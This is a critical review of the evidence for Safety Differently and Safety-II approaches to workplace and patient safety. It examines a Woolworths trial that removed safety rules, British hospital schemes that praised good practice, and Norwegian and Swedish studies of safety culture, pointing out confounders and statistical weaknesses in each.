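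The rule-removal stores may also have improved by an amount too small for the trial to detect, and Oberg reports no direct test of whether they did worse than the workshop stores. The pattern could mean that freedom from rules helps only when people also learn how to use it, that only the workshops helped, or that neither the workshops nor the removal of rules had any effect.

Supermarkets are also a fairly low-risk place to try removing safety rules. The hazards that staff described to the researchers included wet floors, badly made box cutters and aisles congested by a large milk delivery. These can cause painful injuries, but people in the store can see them and often know what to do about them. In other workplaces, a rule may guard against something that no worker has ever seen happen. *The Emperor has no clothes* cites research on deep-sea fishing, in which fatal incident rates halved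 where formal safety structures were in place. That comparison was not an experiment either, but it is a reason not to assume that the supermarket result applies to more dangerous work.

### Attention from researchers and head office

Workers sometimes behave differently because someone is taking an interest in them. Oberg argued that this could not explain the fall in injuries, because the researchers had carried out the same research activities in all three groups. If their attention had reduced injuries, the other groups should have improved too.

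The argument works for the surveys, emails and observations, which all 30 stores received, but not for the workshops. Only ten stores sent their leaders to three safety workshops, spread over the trial, and only those ten had a change programme. Any course that made managers think hard about safety for a year might have had the same effect, even if it didn't teach Safety Differently. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a group of stores with equally long workshops on conventional safety.

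The groups also differed in the other help they received. Oberg writes that head office's safety specialists "naturally fell into a coaching role" with the trial stores and went beyond their normal duties to support them. Staff in those stores also believed that head office was handling their requests for repairs and equipment faster. One store that had identified its box cutters as a serious hazard was able to test other models, and someone asked why it had taken a university trial to get equipment replaced.

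Better knives could reduce injuries without any change in beliefs about safety. Slow repairs were a common complaint across all the stores. In one, a leaking cabinet went unrepaired from Friday to Tuesday, and a customer slipped on Monday night. If the trial led head office to fix such things sooner, some of the improvement may have come from ordinary maintenance, a traditional safety measure. A defender of Safety Differently could reply that local control is supposed to bring about quicker repairs. But that defence holds only if repairs would stay quick once every store had the same freedom and head office was no longer paying attention to a trial.

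*The Emperor has no clothes* argues that involving employees is a long-established Safety-I practice, and cites research in which engaged employees were seven times less likely than disengaged ones to have a lost-time incident. On that view, even a real effect of the workshops would be weak evidence for Safety Differently as a distinct theory. The objection has some force because the workshops combined familiar techniques for involving staff with Dekker's ideas, and the trial did not separate their effects.

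### Injuries that nobody reports

Oberg also accepted that staff in the workshop stores might have reported fewer injuries without having fewer, but said that a change in reporting "was not noticeably observable" over the 12 months. The report does not describe any specific check for this, such as comparing the injury records with sick leave or compensation claims.

Such a check would have been worthwhile. In a comment in the appendix, one respondent objected to being "penalized in a bonus structure" for an incident they might not have been able to influence. This suggests that at least some bonuses at Woolworths depended on incidents, which would give people a reason not to report them. Another comment described the reporting system as "very slow and cumbersome".

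Both problems seem to have been company-wide, so they would distort the comparison only if the programme changed how people responded to them. It could have done so in either direction. Leaders who had just taken responsibility for safety might have been more reluctant to record a failure. But workshops that encouraged open discussion might have brought more injuries to light, in which case the true fall was larger than the recorded one. A lost-time injury is harder to hide than a minor cut because someone is absent, but a manager can keep it from being counted by finding light duties for the injured person, and managers with more freedom may do this more often.

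Two of the trial's supervisors, Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae (associate supervisor), have since criticised the kind of data it relied on. Dekker and Tooma (2022) called incident-based metrics "flawed" in the title of *A capacity index to replace flawed incident-based metrics for worker safety*. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020) listed types of data that safety researchers often misuse, including counts of reported events treated as counts of actual events, and people's descriptions of their own safety behaviour. The manifesto was aimed at the field in general, including their own work.

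Rae and colleagues recommend that researchers avoid broad claims about what causes accidents and instead observe the mechanism that is supposed to make work safer. The Woolworths team partly did this by spending time in the stores and asking about leadership and control. But Oberg reports mostly ratings and quotations on these two topics, and uses the 270 observations mainly as a source of themes. A count of the hazards each store found and fixed, for example, would have shown whether staff who felt more in control also did more about safety.

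Oberg acknowledged that the researchers could not prove that the programme caused the fall in injuries, but called it "the likely explanation". The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that the fall may well have been real and the programme is one of several plausible causes, along with chance, local conditions, extra help from head office and changes in how stores recorded injuries.

### The missing thesis and follow-up

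The report went to Woolworths, which had a stake in the result. Woolworths paid for Oberg's scholarship, and Dekker, who supervised the research, had developed the programme being trialled. Neither fact shows that the results are wrong. Oberg disclosed the funding, and workplace research often happens only if the company pays for it. But the report was not a journal article, so independent reviewers had no chance to ask which test the researchers used or how they chose the stores.

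A fuller account of the trial seemed likely in about April 2017, when the host of the podcast Safety on Tap wrote in the notes for the episode *The evidence is in less safety probably is more safety* that Oberg's PhD was "almost completed". Web searches turn up no thesis, journal article on the trial or later follow-up of the stores, although Griffith University's repository may hold a thesis. The podcast notes contain no further results. The blog post about the film mentions rumours that senior managers at Woolworths found it "a little difficult to let go", but gives no source.

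The lack of a journal article on the trial helps explain why *The Emperor has no clothes* found no peer-reviewed support for Safety Differently four years after the trial ended. The paper's main text does not mention Woolworths. It calls on academics who promote the new approaches to publish their field studies, including methods and results. It also suggests a stricter test for company programmes, using more than 30 companies, several years of data from before and after the change, and matched companies that did not adopt the approach. The Woolworths trial covered one company, with one year of data from before the change and one from after.

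Oberg's advice to Woolworths was more cautious than Dekker's account of the trial. Rather than abolishing the company's safety pack, Oberg proposed moving its legal and administrative parts into an audit that store managers already completed, and keeping the team talks and other activities. Oberg also recommended rolling out the workshops, training the safety specialists as coaches and consulting stores before introducing new safety programmes. Oberg made no specific recommendation on injuries because the researchers expected better morale and engagement to reduce them.

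The lack of a follow-up matters more for this trial than it would for a trial of new equipment. When a store stops doing its monthly checks, the staff still remember what was on the list, and most of the hazards are still under control. Over time, equipment wears out and new staff arrive who never saw the list. Any harm from dropping the rules might take several years to appear, and the benefit of a workshop might fade over the same period as the people who attended it leave.

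## Two British hospital projects that reported better clinical results

Hospitals offer a more direct test of Safety-II than the Woolworths trial did. But the claim that Safety-II tools help patients depends heavily on the two British projects with clinical results in the 2025 review by Birkeli and colleagues. One aimed to reduce antibiotic use in a children's intensive care unit in Birmingham, and the other aimed to reduce cardiac arrests in an acute medical unit in Lanarkshire, Scotland.

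### How Learning from Excellence works

Learning from Excellence began in the Birmingham unit in 2014. Its founder, the intensive care consultant Adrian Plunkett, had once been a patient and written to the hospital to thank the staff. According to Ideas Alliance's *Learning from Excellence*, he later met one of them by chance and learned that nobody had passed on his thanks.

Kelly, Blake and Plunkett (2016) describe the scheme in *Learning from excellence in healthcare*. Staff who see a colleague do good work fill in an online form, which sits next to the hospital's error-reporting form. There are no rules about what counts as excellent. The colleague receives an automatic email, and a small team of clinical staff reads every report and sends the department a weekly summary. For some reports, the team also holds an hour-long meeting with the reporter and the colleague they praised. These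 meetings use appreciative inquiry and cover any workarounds that helped. One meeting looked at a nurse's more efficient way of giving peritoneal dialysis, a treatment that filters the blood through the lining of the abdomen.

The scheme could therefore improve care both by encouraging people to repeat what they were praised for and by teaching others how to do it through the meetings. Only the meetings involve studying how work succeeds, since a thank-you email can motivate someone even if nobody learns anything about the ward. The meetings are also harder to organise. *Implementing Learning from Excellence in a postanaesthesia care unit* (2025) reports that staff in a Norwegian recovery unit had only about five minutes for each interview. They found much of the learning superficial, and hearing that some colleagues had communicated well did not make the others better at it.

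Some laboratory evidence also supports the first route. *Good Saves*, a 2023 paper about American emergency doctors in training, cites an experiment by the psychologists Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach. Participants learned most from their own successes and least from their own failures, but they learned about equally from other people's successes and failures. If hospital staff learn the same way, the recipient of an excellence report should learn more from it than colleagues who read about it.

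The scheme's supporters intended it to be used alongside incident reporting. A 2020 article in the safety magazine HindSight presents it as a complement to learning from failure. Cooper also defended incident reports in a published reply to Kelly and colleagues, noting that national analysis of them had helped set priorities for vaccination and hospital discharge.

### Praise for good antibiotic prescriptions

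The Birmingham unit first used the scheme to improve antibiotic prescriptions in a small pilot. The share that met a "gold standard" rose from 18 to 35 percent (p = .045). If the team checked equal numbers before and after, that p-value corresponds to about 55 prescriptions each time. The team also displayed good prescriptions, sent out bulletins and taught staff face to face, so praise was only one of several possible causes.

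In the larger project, in 2017, Jones, Isaac and colleagues set out to cut antibiotic use in the 31-bed unit by more than 5 percent (*Impact of Positive Feedback on Antimicrobial Stewardship*, 2019). Doctors in intensive care have to treat suspected sepsis quickly, but heavy use of antibiotics encourages resistant bacteria.

The project team checked four to eight beds a day. If a prescription was legible and gave the reason for treatment and a date for review, they sent an excellence report to the person who wrote it. They also praised staff who gave new antibiotics promptly. From July to December 2017 they generated 554 reports and held 76 appreciative interviews of 10 to 15 minutes. The interviews produced further ideas for improvement, and the team put some of them into practice.

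| Measure | Start of project | End of project | Did the team praise staff for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription met the gold standard | 46% | 73% | Yes |
| Staff recorded when they decided to treat | 47% | 47% | As part of prompt treatment |
| Staff recorded when they gave the drug | 90% | 100% | As part of prompt treatment |
| Notes showed a review in the past 24 hours | 36% | 66% | No |
| Nurse confirmed a review in the past 24 hours | 38% | 65% | No |

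The improvement in prescriptions is fairly convincing. The team plotted the results every week and moved the average line only after eight weeks in a row fell on the same side of it. If nothing had changed, any given run of eight weeks would meet that rule by chance about 1 time in 128. Prescribing may already have been improving, since the pilot ended at 35 percent and this project started at 46 percent. But that earlier 11-point rise took more than a year, and the new 27-point rise took less time.

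Antibiotic use fell as well. In the second half of 2016 the unit used 12,734 doses over 5,935 bed-days, or 2.15 doses per bed-day. A year later it used 11,837 doses over 5,888 bed-days, or 2.01 per bed-day. Jones and colleagues report a fall of 6.5 percent, but the unrounded rates give 6.3 percent. Use of meropenem, an antibiotic that works against many kinds of bacteria, fell from 0.37 to 0.30 doses per bed-day, or 17.6 percent based on unrounded rates. At the 2016 rates, the unit would have used about 800 more doses in the second half of 2017, nearly half of them meropenem.

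### Other explanations for the fall in antibiotic use

This result is weaker than the one for prescriptions because it compares two six-month totals from a single unit, with no control group or significance test. Antibiotic use also varies greatly from patient to patient. A very ill child given three antibiotics three times a day for a month would receive nine doses a day, against an average of about two. If the unit had had four fewer such children in 2017, and average patients in their beds, it would have used about 830 fewer doses, slightly more than the whole fall. The two groups of patients had almost the same median age, length of stay and severity score, but a few extreme cases hardly affect a median.

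Antibiotic use may also have been falling already. The National Health Service required hospitals to reduce it every year, and the hospital's antibiotics committee continued its normal work during the project. Data from several earlier years would have shown whether use in 2017 differed from the earlier trend.

A supply restriction on piperacillin-tazobactam, another antibiotic that works against many bacteria, further complicates the comparison. Jones and colleagues expected the hospital's limits on the drug during the project to increase meropenem use, so the fall in meropenem is more impressive than it looks. But the restriction could also have distorted the total, because replacing a drug given three or four times a day with one given once a day would reduce the number of doses even if patients spent just as long on antibiotics. Days of treatment per patient would have been a better measure,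 but Jones and colleagues did not have the resources to collect it.

It is also unclear how better-written prescriptions would reduce antibiotic use. Doctors were already choosing an appropriate drug more than 95 percent of the time, so there was little room to improve drug choice. Jones and colleagues suggest that a written review date prompted doctors to stop treatment sooner. The increase in daily reviews fits this explanation, but the team did not measure when treatment stopped. The checks themselves may also have encouraged reviews. The team regularly asked bedside nurses whether the ward round had discussed the patient's antibiotics, which may have given nurses a reason to raise the subject.

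Even if the project reduced antibiotic use, it did not test the effect of introducing Learning from Excellence. The scheme had been running in the unit since 2014, and staff were already filing 50 to 100 reports a month, so it was present in both of the periods that Jones and colleagues compared. The difference in 2017 was that a project team inspected prescriptions and sent praise for specific behaviour. This is close to audit and feedback, a long-established method in which hospitals measure what clinicians do and tell them the results. To show that praise made the difference, rather than feedback in general, the team would have needed a second group of prescribers who received corrections equally often. The Norwegian controlled study by Birkeli and colleagues found no effect on safety culture, but it tested the introduction of the scheme itself, so the two results do not contradict each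 other.

Lower antibiotic use benefits patients only if the avoided doses were unnecessary, and much of the benefit comes later, when fewer infections are resistant to treatment. Jones and colleagues did not measure resistance, but they found no significant change in hospital-acquired infections. There were 41 deaths among 704 admissions in 2016 and 41 among 696 in 2017. That is reassuring, but with so few deaths, the true change in the death rate could have been anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of about half.

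### More praise, more change?

Jones and colleagues noticed that praise seemed to improve prescriptions but not the recording of decision times. They suggested a dose-response relationship, in which people change more when they receive more praise. About 30 people wrote prescriptions, many times a day, while about 300 could be involved in starting treatment for a new infection, which happened less often. If half of the 554 reports went to each group, prescribers would have received about nine each on average, and people in the larger group less than one.

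The idea is plausible. *From intermittent antibiotic point prevalence surveys to quality improvement* (2013), a paper on Scottish hospitals, cites a large review that found feedback may work better when people receive it more than once and when it comes from a supervisor or colleague. The review also found that feedback may work better when performance starts low, but this cannot explain the difference in Birmingham, where the two measures started at nearly the same level, 46 and 47 percent.

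Still, two behaviours are too few to establish a dose-response relationship, and these two differ in other ways. A doctor can add a review date while writing a prescription, but noting the exact time of a decision is an extra task when a child may be deteriorating. The theory is also hard to reconcile with daily reviews, which improved by about 30 points although nobody was praised for them. A direct test would randomly assign prescribers to receive different amounts of praise for the same behaviour.

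Other hospitals have tried similar schemes, but none has confirmed the fall in antibiotic use. *Using positive reinforcement to improve prescribing behaviours at a large teaching hospital* (Saba, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest attempt, in which prescribers at a 100-bed intensive care unit, also in Birmingham, received certificates if they met every required standard. At the start, ten of about 34 prescriptions (29 percent) met the standard, a sample so small that the true share could easily have been 15 or 45 percent. The project also compared the unit only with its own earlier performance.

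*From audit to applause* (Trisler, Volosky and Oleksiuk, 2026) describes a Pittsburgh hospital that recognised 222 good antibiotic decisions in 2025, mostly decisions to stop or avoid unnecessary treatment. Of the 32 prescribers who answered a survey, 20 agreed that they now thought more deliberately about using antibiotics carefully. But the survey's response rate was 29 percent, and the team did not assess whether antibiotic use changed. *Learning from Excellence as the first step in Appreciative Inquiry* (Higgins, Masters and colleagues, 2017) describes a month-long pilot of Learning from Excellence in a Dublin maternity hospital. The pilot produced nominations for 18 teams and 27 individuals but no clinical measurements.

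### Fewer cardiac arrests at Wishaw General Hospital

The Scottish project, a two-year effort at Wishaw General Hospital, measured actual harm. *Collaborative approach to reducing cardiac arrests in an acute medical unit* (McGregor, Chohan and O'Reilly, 2017) reports 4.3 cardiac arrests per 1,000 patients who left the unit or died there from October 2014 to February 2016. From March to December 2016 the rate was 1.1 per 1,000, a fall of 74 percent. Birkeli and colleagues' review gives the first figure as 4.3 per 100, apparently a misprint, which would make the fall 97 percent.

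In the text, McGregor and colleagues give arrest rates but not the number of arrests. If 500 patients left the unit each month, the old rate would produce about 21 arrests in ten months and the new rate five or six. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. However, they name no change that began in March 2016, and choosing the dividing date after seeing the data tends to exaggerate a fall.

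Patients' vital signs often worsen for 8 to 12 hours before a cardiac arrest, which gives staff time to act. The team began by reviewing case notes to find out which warning signs staff had missed, and the most common was hypoxia, or low oxygen in the blood. Staff then tested a series of changes:

- They moved routine observations away from the busy 8 a.m. period and put boards outside rooms showing when the next set was due. The share of patients with complete observations rose from 60 to 95 percent, and later reached 100 percent for several checks in a row.
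- They recorded each patient's target oxygen level in one place, and recognition of hypoxia rose from 60 to 90 percent.
- They introduced a short checklist for responding to hypoxia, and the share of complete responses rose from 25 to 60 percent.
- They began the daily safety briefing with the sickest patients. The nurse in charge had known about all the high-risk patients 60 percent of the time, and this rose to 90 percent.

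"Save of the Month" was the part inspired by Safety-II. Staff chose a patient whose care had gone very well, displayed an anonymous account in the staff room and discussed the case. They said this made them proud of their work. Later the team asked them why the care had gone well and used the answers to think of further changes to test.

McGregor and colleagues collected no data on "Save of the Month". They say they based some of their changes on it but do not specify which, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of each change. Birkeli and colleagues nevertheless cite the project as evidence that Learning from Excellence had a positive impact on cardiac arrests. A summary from NHS Education for Scotland describes the same project only in terms of recognising and treating hypoxia.

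The case for Safety-II is stronger in another part of the project. When the team compared work-as-done with work-as-imagined, they found that clinicians wrote a patient's target oxygen level in any of four places. The support workers who measured oxygen looked at only one of them, so they could miss a dangerous reading. An observer could discover this on an ordinary day, before a patient deteriorated. But the team had started its search from past failures, and its solution was to make everyone use the same chart. The project's main hypothesis, that standard procedures would reduce unwanted variation, is also closer to Safety-I. At most, the Wishaw project is evidence for combining the two approaches.

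### Wider trends, timing and resuscitation orders

The project began in July 2014, three months before the baseline period, so the baseline does not measure conditions before the project. Staff had achieved complete observations by autumn 2015, about five months before arrests fell. The work on recognising and treating hypoxia mostly came later, so its timing fits the fall in arrests better.

Cardiac arrests were also becoming less common elsewhere. The unit accounted for 26 percent of the hospital's arrests during the baseline period and 11 percent afterwards. For every 100 arrests in the rest of the hospital, the unit had about 35 before and 12 after, a relative fall of 65 percent. Since the unit's own rate fell by 74 percent, arrests in the rest of the hospital probably fell too, by about a quarter if patient numbers stayed steady. According to a later poster from NHSScotland, the cardiac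 arrest rate in Scotland's acute hospitals fell by 28 percent. The wider trend could explain some, but not most, of the fall at Wishaw.

The health board had chosen seven wards in three hospitals because they had the highest cardiac arrest rates, so some improvement was likely through regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The other six wards did not improve as much, which suggests that something more happened in this unit. But because seven wards were trying to improve and only this one succeeded, its result may partly be due to chance.

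The cardiac arrest rate could also have fallen without anyone living longer. McGregor and colleagues counted only patients who received chest compressions or defibrillation after a call to the resuscitation team, so the rate would fall if doctors more often agreed in advance not to resuscitate dying patients. They did not measure resuscitation orders, and they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this explanation from better treatment. The hospital's standardised death rate did fall during the project, but they could not say whether the project had contributed.

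*Reducing cardiac arrests in the acute admissions unit* (Beckett, Inglis and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier Scottish project, in Stirling, that aimed for fewer than one arrest per 1,000 admissions. Staff introduced a structured response to deteriorating patients, analysed adverse events and improved end-of-life decisions. McGregor and colleagues cite the project as one of those in Britain that had already reduced cardiac arrests. None of its three measures involved learning from success, so a hospital can apparently achieve such improvement without "Save of the Month".

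Some of the gains at Wishaw were also fragile. Staff responded to hypoxia less reliably when the project's leader went on leave. Early in 2016, patients with sepsis were less likely to get antibiotics within an hour, although this later returned to normal. Web searches found no attempt to repeat the project, even though the team planned to spread its changes to other wards. A useful trial would introduce the oxygen chart and the checklist on every ward, and "Save of the Month" on a randomly chosen half of them.

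## Two Scandinavian studies that found little or no change in safety culture

Neither British hospital project could isolate the effect of learning from success, because each team made other changes at the same time. A Norwegian hospital came closer by introducing Learning from Excellence in one unit but not in another. But Birkeli and colleagues measured safety culture there, not harm to patients. A Swedish team also used culture surveys to follow a neonatal unit whose staff met regularly to discuss work that had gone well.

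Both teams had a reason to measure culture, since hospitals with better scores on culture surveys tend to have fewer adverse events. But this is only a correlation, and good staffing, for example, may both raise the scores by making nurses happier and reduce adverse events.

### Learning from Excellence in a Norwegian recovery unit

The Norwegian scheme began in November 2022 in a 25-bed postanaesthesia care unit, where patients recover from surgery and some of the sickest stay overnight. Its nurses already held briefings about errors and risks, using the Green Cross method. One nurse later described being weighed down each morning by hearing ten things the evening shift had done wrong. For the new scheme, staff filed excellence reports by phone, and every two weeks a small team chose two to explore further.

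For comparison, Birkeli and colleagues used one of the hospital's surgical intensive care units, which had the Green Cross method but not Learning from Excellence. Each unit kept the same managers from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers used Norway's national hospital staff survey, which this hospital sends out every March. They took results from 2021 and 2022, before the scheme began, and from 2023 and 2024, after it had begun. Staff completed 255 surveys in the recovery unit, with an average response rate of 81 percent, and 394 in the intensive care unit, with an average of 77 percent. With response rates this high, the result is unlikely to reflect only the views of a few enthusiasts.

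The analysis covered four groups of statements: work engagement (including job satisfaction, training and feedback), teamwork climate (including help from colleagues and cooperation between professions), working conditions (equipment, workload and breaks) and safety climate (reporting incidents, discussing mistakes and speaking up). The researchers registered the study in March 2023, the month of the first survey after the scheme began, and chose the four groups in line with that registration. This left them less room to pick favourable results afterwards than Oberg had in the Woolworths trial.

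### Comparing the changes in the two units

Birkeli and colleagues counted an answer as positive if the person agreed or strongly agreed with the statement. They used logistic regression, which works with odds instead of percentages. If 84 out of 100 answers are positive, the odds are 84 to 16, or 5.25.

In the intensive care unit, the odds of a positive answer about work engagement rose 17 percent, from 5.25 before November 2022 to 6.14 afterwards. In the recovery unit they rose 23 percent, from 7.71 to 9.51. The odds in the recovery unit therefore ended about 5 percent higher (1.23/1.17 = 1.05) than if they had risen at the same rate as in intensive care. This extra change, called the interaction of time and unit, is the study's estimate of the scheme's effect.

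This is the equivalent for odds of subtracting the comparison group's change in rates. It accounts for the recovery unit's better starting scores and for any change that affected the two units equally, such as the end of the pandemic.

| Group of statements | Positive answers in intensive care, before and after | Positive answers in the recovery unit, before and after | Odds ratio for the scheme | Approximate 95% interval |
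|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work engagement | 84.0% → 86.0% | 88.5% → 90.5% | 1.05 | 0.71 to 1.57 |
| Teamwork climate | 85.0% → 85.5% | 88.5% → 91.5% | 1.34 | 0.86 to 2.10 |
| Working conditions | 74.5% → 80.1% | 81.5% → 87.6% | 1.16 | 0.72 to 1.88 |
| Safety climate | 84.0% → 84.6% | 90.0% → 89.0% | 0.86 | 0.58 to 1.27 |

Birkeli and colleagues published their results as log odds. The percentages, odds ratios and intervals in the table were converted from those figures and do not appear in their article. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the scheme had no effect, and all four intervals include 1.

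### How large an effect the study could have missed

The study therefore found no clear effect, but it did not rule one out. Before they had results, Birkeli and colleagues defined small, medium and large effects. By those definitions, the intervals include a medium-sized benefit to work engagement and working conditions, a large benefit to teamwork, and medium-sized harm to safety climate.

These effects look smaller as percentages because most answers were positive to begin with. If the recovery unit had followed the trend in intensive care, about 90.0 percent of its answers on work engagement would have been positive after November 2022 (interval 86.5 to 93.4 percent). The actual figure was 90.5 percent. Across all four groups of statements, the scheme could have changed the share of positive answers by as much as 6 percentage points in either direction.

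The true intervals are probably wider still, because the analysis apparently treated each answer as if it came from a different person. For work engagement, the standard error for the intensive care unit before the scheme is what about 1,080 independent answers would produce, which is roughly 180 people multiplied by the six statements in the group. The same calculation for the other three groups of statements, which have five, three and six statements, also gives about 180 people.

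But answers from the same nurse tend to be similar, which creates the same problem as similar answers from colleagues in one Woolworths store. If each person's answers had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the standard error would be nearly 60 percent larger, and the interval for work engagement would run from 0.56 to 1.98. On the other hand, many of the same people probably answered every year, and a habitually cheerful nurse would raise the score both before and after, without distorting the change. The researchers could not use this because the hospital's reports did not identify individuals.

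Because only one unit had the scheme, no analysis of the survey answers can separate its effect from those of other changes in that unit. If the recovery unit had also gained a popular new colleague or a better rota in 2023, the improvement would appear in the analysis as an effect of Learning from Excellence.

### Two rather different units

The intensive care unit was a convenient comparison for the recovery unit, but not a close match. It treated 40 to 50 patients a month, while the recovery unit treated more than 800. About 90 percent of its nurses had specialist training in critical care, compared with half in the recovery unit. Before the scheme began, the recovery unit scored significantly higher on three of the four groups of statements. Birkeli and colleagues considered using a recovery unit at another hospital, but thought it would differ in other ways and its survey results would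 be hard to get.

The two units also differed in what happened afterwards, which matters more than their difference at the start. Staff numbers in intensive care rose from 121 to 132 in 2023 and 141 in 2024, and the unit began to staff weekends as fully as weekdays. Birkeli and colleagues think this is the most likely reason its scores for working conditions rose significantly. But the recovery unit's score for working conditions rose by about as much, although it had between 77 and 81 staff throughout.

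The odds of a positive answer about working conditions in the recovery unit rose by a factor of 1.60 (approximate interval 1.08 to 2.38), which is statistically significant. Without a comparison unit, the researchers would have reported this as a success, but the comparison with intensive care removes most of the improvement. If intensive care improved because it hired more people, and the recovery unit did not hire, the comparison removes too much, and the scheme may have done more for working conditions than the table suggests. However, the theory behind Learning from Excellence does not predict shorter hours or easier breaks, so it would be odd if this were the scheme's main effect.

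High initial scores also limited what the survey could detect. Nine in ten answers on safety climate were already positive, and a nurse who moved from "agree" to "strongly agree" would not have changed the result. None of the survey's statements covered whether staff learned from work that went well. Several safety climate statements concern errors and incidents, which a scheme about excellence might not affect even if it worked as intended.

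The analysis averages the 2023 and 2024 surveys, which may also have obscured an effect. The March 2023 survey came only four months after the scheme began, and the unit did not start its monthly discussions of successful work until the following winter. Any effect of those discussions would appear only in the 2024 survey.

Birkeli and colleagues did not count adverse events, but they suggest that later studies might. This would be practical in the recovery unit, which treated about 850 patients a month. Birkeli and colleagues cite estimates that 14 to 30 percent of surgical procedures involve an adverse event. Even at the lower figure, about 120 of each month's patients would suffer some harm during their hospital stay, though much of it would occur outside the unit. A study of harm there would avoid the very small numbers that make most such studies inconclusive.

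### Praise, envy and a nurse nobody reported

The same unit's staff were much more positive about the scheme in interviews. *Implementing Learning from Excellence in a postanaesthesia care unit* covers six group discussions with 17 nurses and seven physicians in May and June 2023. Participants said that colleagues thanked one another more and that patients noticed how kind the staff were to each other. A doctor in training found the reports reassuring because silence had been the only sign that you were doing all right in anaesthesiology.

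They also worried about people who received no reports. Several thought that popular and outgoing colleagues would get the most, and three physicians compared the reports to "likes" on social media. One person remembered a colleague's complaint: "I go home tired every day, but I never get one." At first, staff read out an example of good work before every shift for a week and named the person who had done it. One nurse admitted to thinking more about the person than about the event. The unit stopped the readings after six months, partly for this reason.

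The interviews and the survey do not necessarily conflict. Birkeli and colleagues suggest that staff who felt overlooked may help explain why work engagement did not improve. If praise encouraged some people and discouraged others, the average could stay the same. A real improvement in feedback may also have barely changed the score, because only one of the six statements on work engagement is about receiving constructive feedback. If agreement with that statement rose by 10 points and the other five stayed the same, the overall score would rise by less than 2 points. The hospital's reports gave only one percentage for all six statements combined, so the researchers could not examine feedback separately.

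There are also reasons to discount the praise a little, in line with the pattern Kletter and colleagues found across positive psychology interventions. The interviewees were volunteers, and five of the 24 belonged to the team that ran the scheme. Birkeli, who had worked in the unit and advised that team, led the nurses' discussions. Criticism under those conditions deserves more weight than praise. The survey's null result also deserves more weight, since Birkeli had no obvious reason to want the scheme to fail.

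The staff's comments about reporting raise a bigger problem for the theory. They assumed that a report had to describe something extraordinary, whereas Safety-II's supporters are interested in ordinary work. One nurse said that noticing a patient getting worse did not qualify because it was part of the job. Another nurse had kept a patient in the unit overnight despite the inconvenience, and the patient then had to go back to the operating room. The nurse thought others could have learned from the observations behind that decision, but a colleague would have had to notice and report them, and nobody did.

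The form put people off. At first it had two questions, about who had done something excellent and what they had done. A few weeks later the team added two more, about what others could learn from it and how to make it happen more often. Nurses found the added questions as tiresome as an incident report. One laughed about having praised a colleague for keeping patients moving through the unit and then given the same thing as the lesson.

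The scheme did lead to one definite change. After two reports praised a meeting at which several specialists had discussed a patient before the ward round, the unit made such meetings compulsory for its sickest patients. By April 2023 it was holding them every time. Nurses had wanted this for years, so the reports seem to have prompted the unit to act on an existing idea. Everyone interviewed believed the meetings had made patients safer, but nobody measured their effect on safety.

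### Green Line huddles in a Swedish neonatal unit

Green Line, a scheme at a neonatal intensive care unit in Jönköping, Sweden, was based partly on the idea that nurses who find it a burden to write about success might find it easier to talk about it. *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles* (Wahl, Stenmarker and Ros, 2022) describes how the unit's staff developed the scheme in close cooperation with Erik Hollnagel, who attended one of the early meetings. If the scheme failed, it would be hard to blame its designers' misunderstanding of Safety-II.

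The unit had 16 beds and about 67 nurses, assistant nurses and doctors. From October 2018, staff who could leave their work met for five to ten minutes in the afternoon. The shift coordinator asked open questions. One was "How have we succeeded today?", and another was about what staff had done to make sure every child was fed. Afterwards they marked the meeting with a colour to show whether people had learned from ordinary work, learned from something that went wrong, only reported a problem or not reflected at all. Eight to ten people usually came. The unit later cut the meetings from daily to twice a week, and did not hold all of those.

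Staff received a questionnaire four times. It had 11 statements on safety culture, which they scored from 1 (totally disagree) to 5 (fully agree). The first survey went out in the month the meetings began. The table gives the response rates, and the median scores for three of the statements.

| | October 2018 | March 2019 | October 2019 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 41 of 69 | 37 of 69 | 39 of 69 | 34 of 77 |
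| Response rate | 59% | 54% | 56% | 44% |
| "In my workplace, we learn from what works well" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "I dare to talk about my mistakes" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "I point out when I think something is about to go wrong" | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The first statement almost directly measures what the meetings were meant to achieve, and the Norwegian survey had nothing similar. The median response to this statement was 4 at the start and unchanged more than two years later. Staff may have thought they learned from success before the meetings began.

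The only significant change over time was that staff were less likely in December 2020 than in October 2019 to say that they pointed out when something was about to go wrong. This may be chance. If nothing had changed and the answers to the 11 statements were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 43 percent. The score had also risen before it fell back to where it began. Wahl and colleagues mention changes in management and in the running of the meetings as possible reasons, and by December 2020 the hospital was also dealing with Covid-19.

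The Swedish study is weaker evidence of no effect than the Norwegian one. It had no comparison unit, and with fewer than 40 replies in most rounds, it could reliably detect only a large shift, of around two-thirds of a standard deviation. About half the staff did not reply, and Birkeli and colleagues rated the risk of bias from this as high in their 2025 review. Only six of the 151 replies came from doctors. Wahl and colleagues explain that the work began as an improvement project, not as research, and that short meetings were never very likely to change a unit's culture. They reported the survey because the managers had hoped for such a change.

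### Why success was hard to discuss

The interviews are more informative than the scores. Wahl interviewed 14 staff members in December 2020 and January 2021, for an average of 14 minutes each. Most liked the meetings. The unit's staff work in separate rooms and may not see each other all day, so some valued the chance to come together. But the interviewees found it difficult to learn much from what had gone well.

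One problem was that staff took good results for granted and didn't notice when accidents didn't happen. When asked for examples of good results, they tended to give the same ones. One nurse recalled a discussion of how well people had covered for each other during coffee breaks, and said there was nothing to learn from it. Some complained that the meetings dealt more with working hours and breaks than with caring for the babies.

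The clearest benefit to a patient came from discussing a mistake. The unit stocked two strengths of naloxone, a drug that reverses the effects of opioids. After an error with the drug, staff discussed it in a Green Line meeting. When the same error nearly happened again, a nurse spotted it before anyone gave the drug, and a manager linked this to the earlier discussion. This is only one case, and although the meeting was designed for Safety-II, the result is the kind that Safety-I meetings are supposed to produce.

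Hollnagel would not object to this, since he wanted people to learn from both success and failure. But some of the unit's staff thought they were meant to talk only about good things. One wrote in the 2020 survey that nobody dared to say anything negative. If others felt the same, a safety meeting could have kept people from mentioning a hazard. One comment can't establish that, and the scores for daring to talk about mistakes did not fall, but the risk is worth watching for when starting such a meeting.

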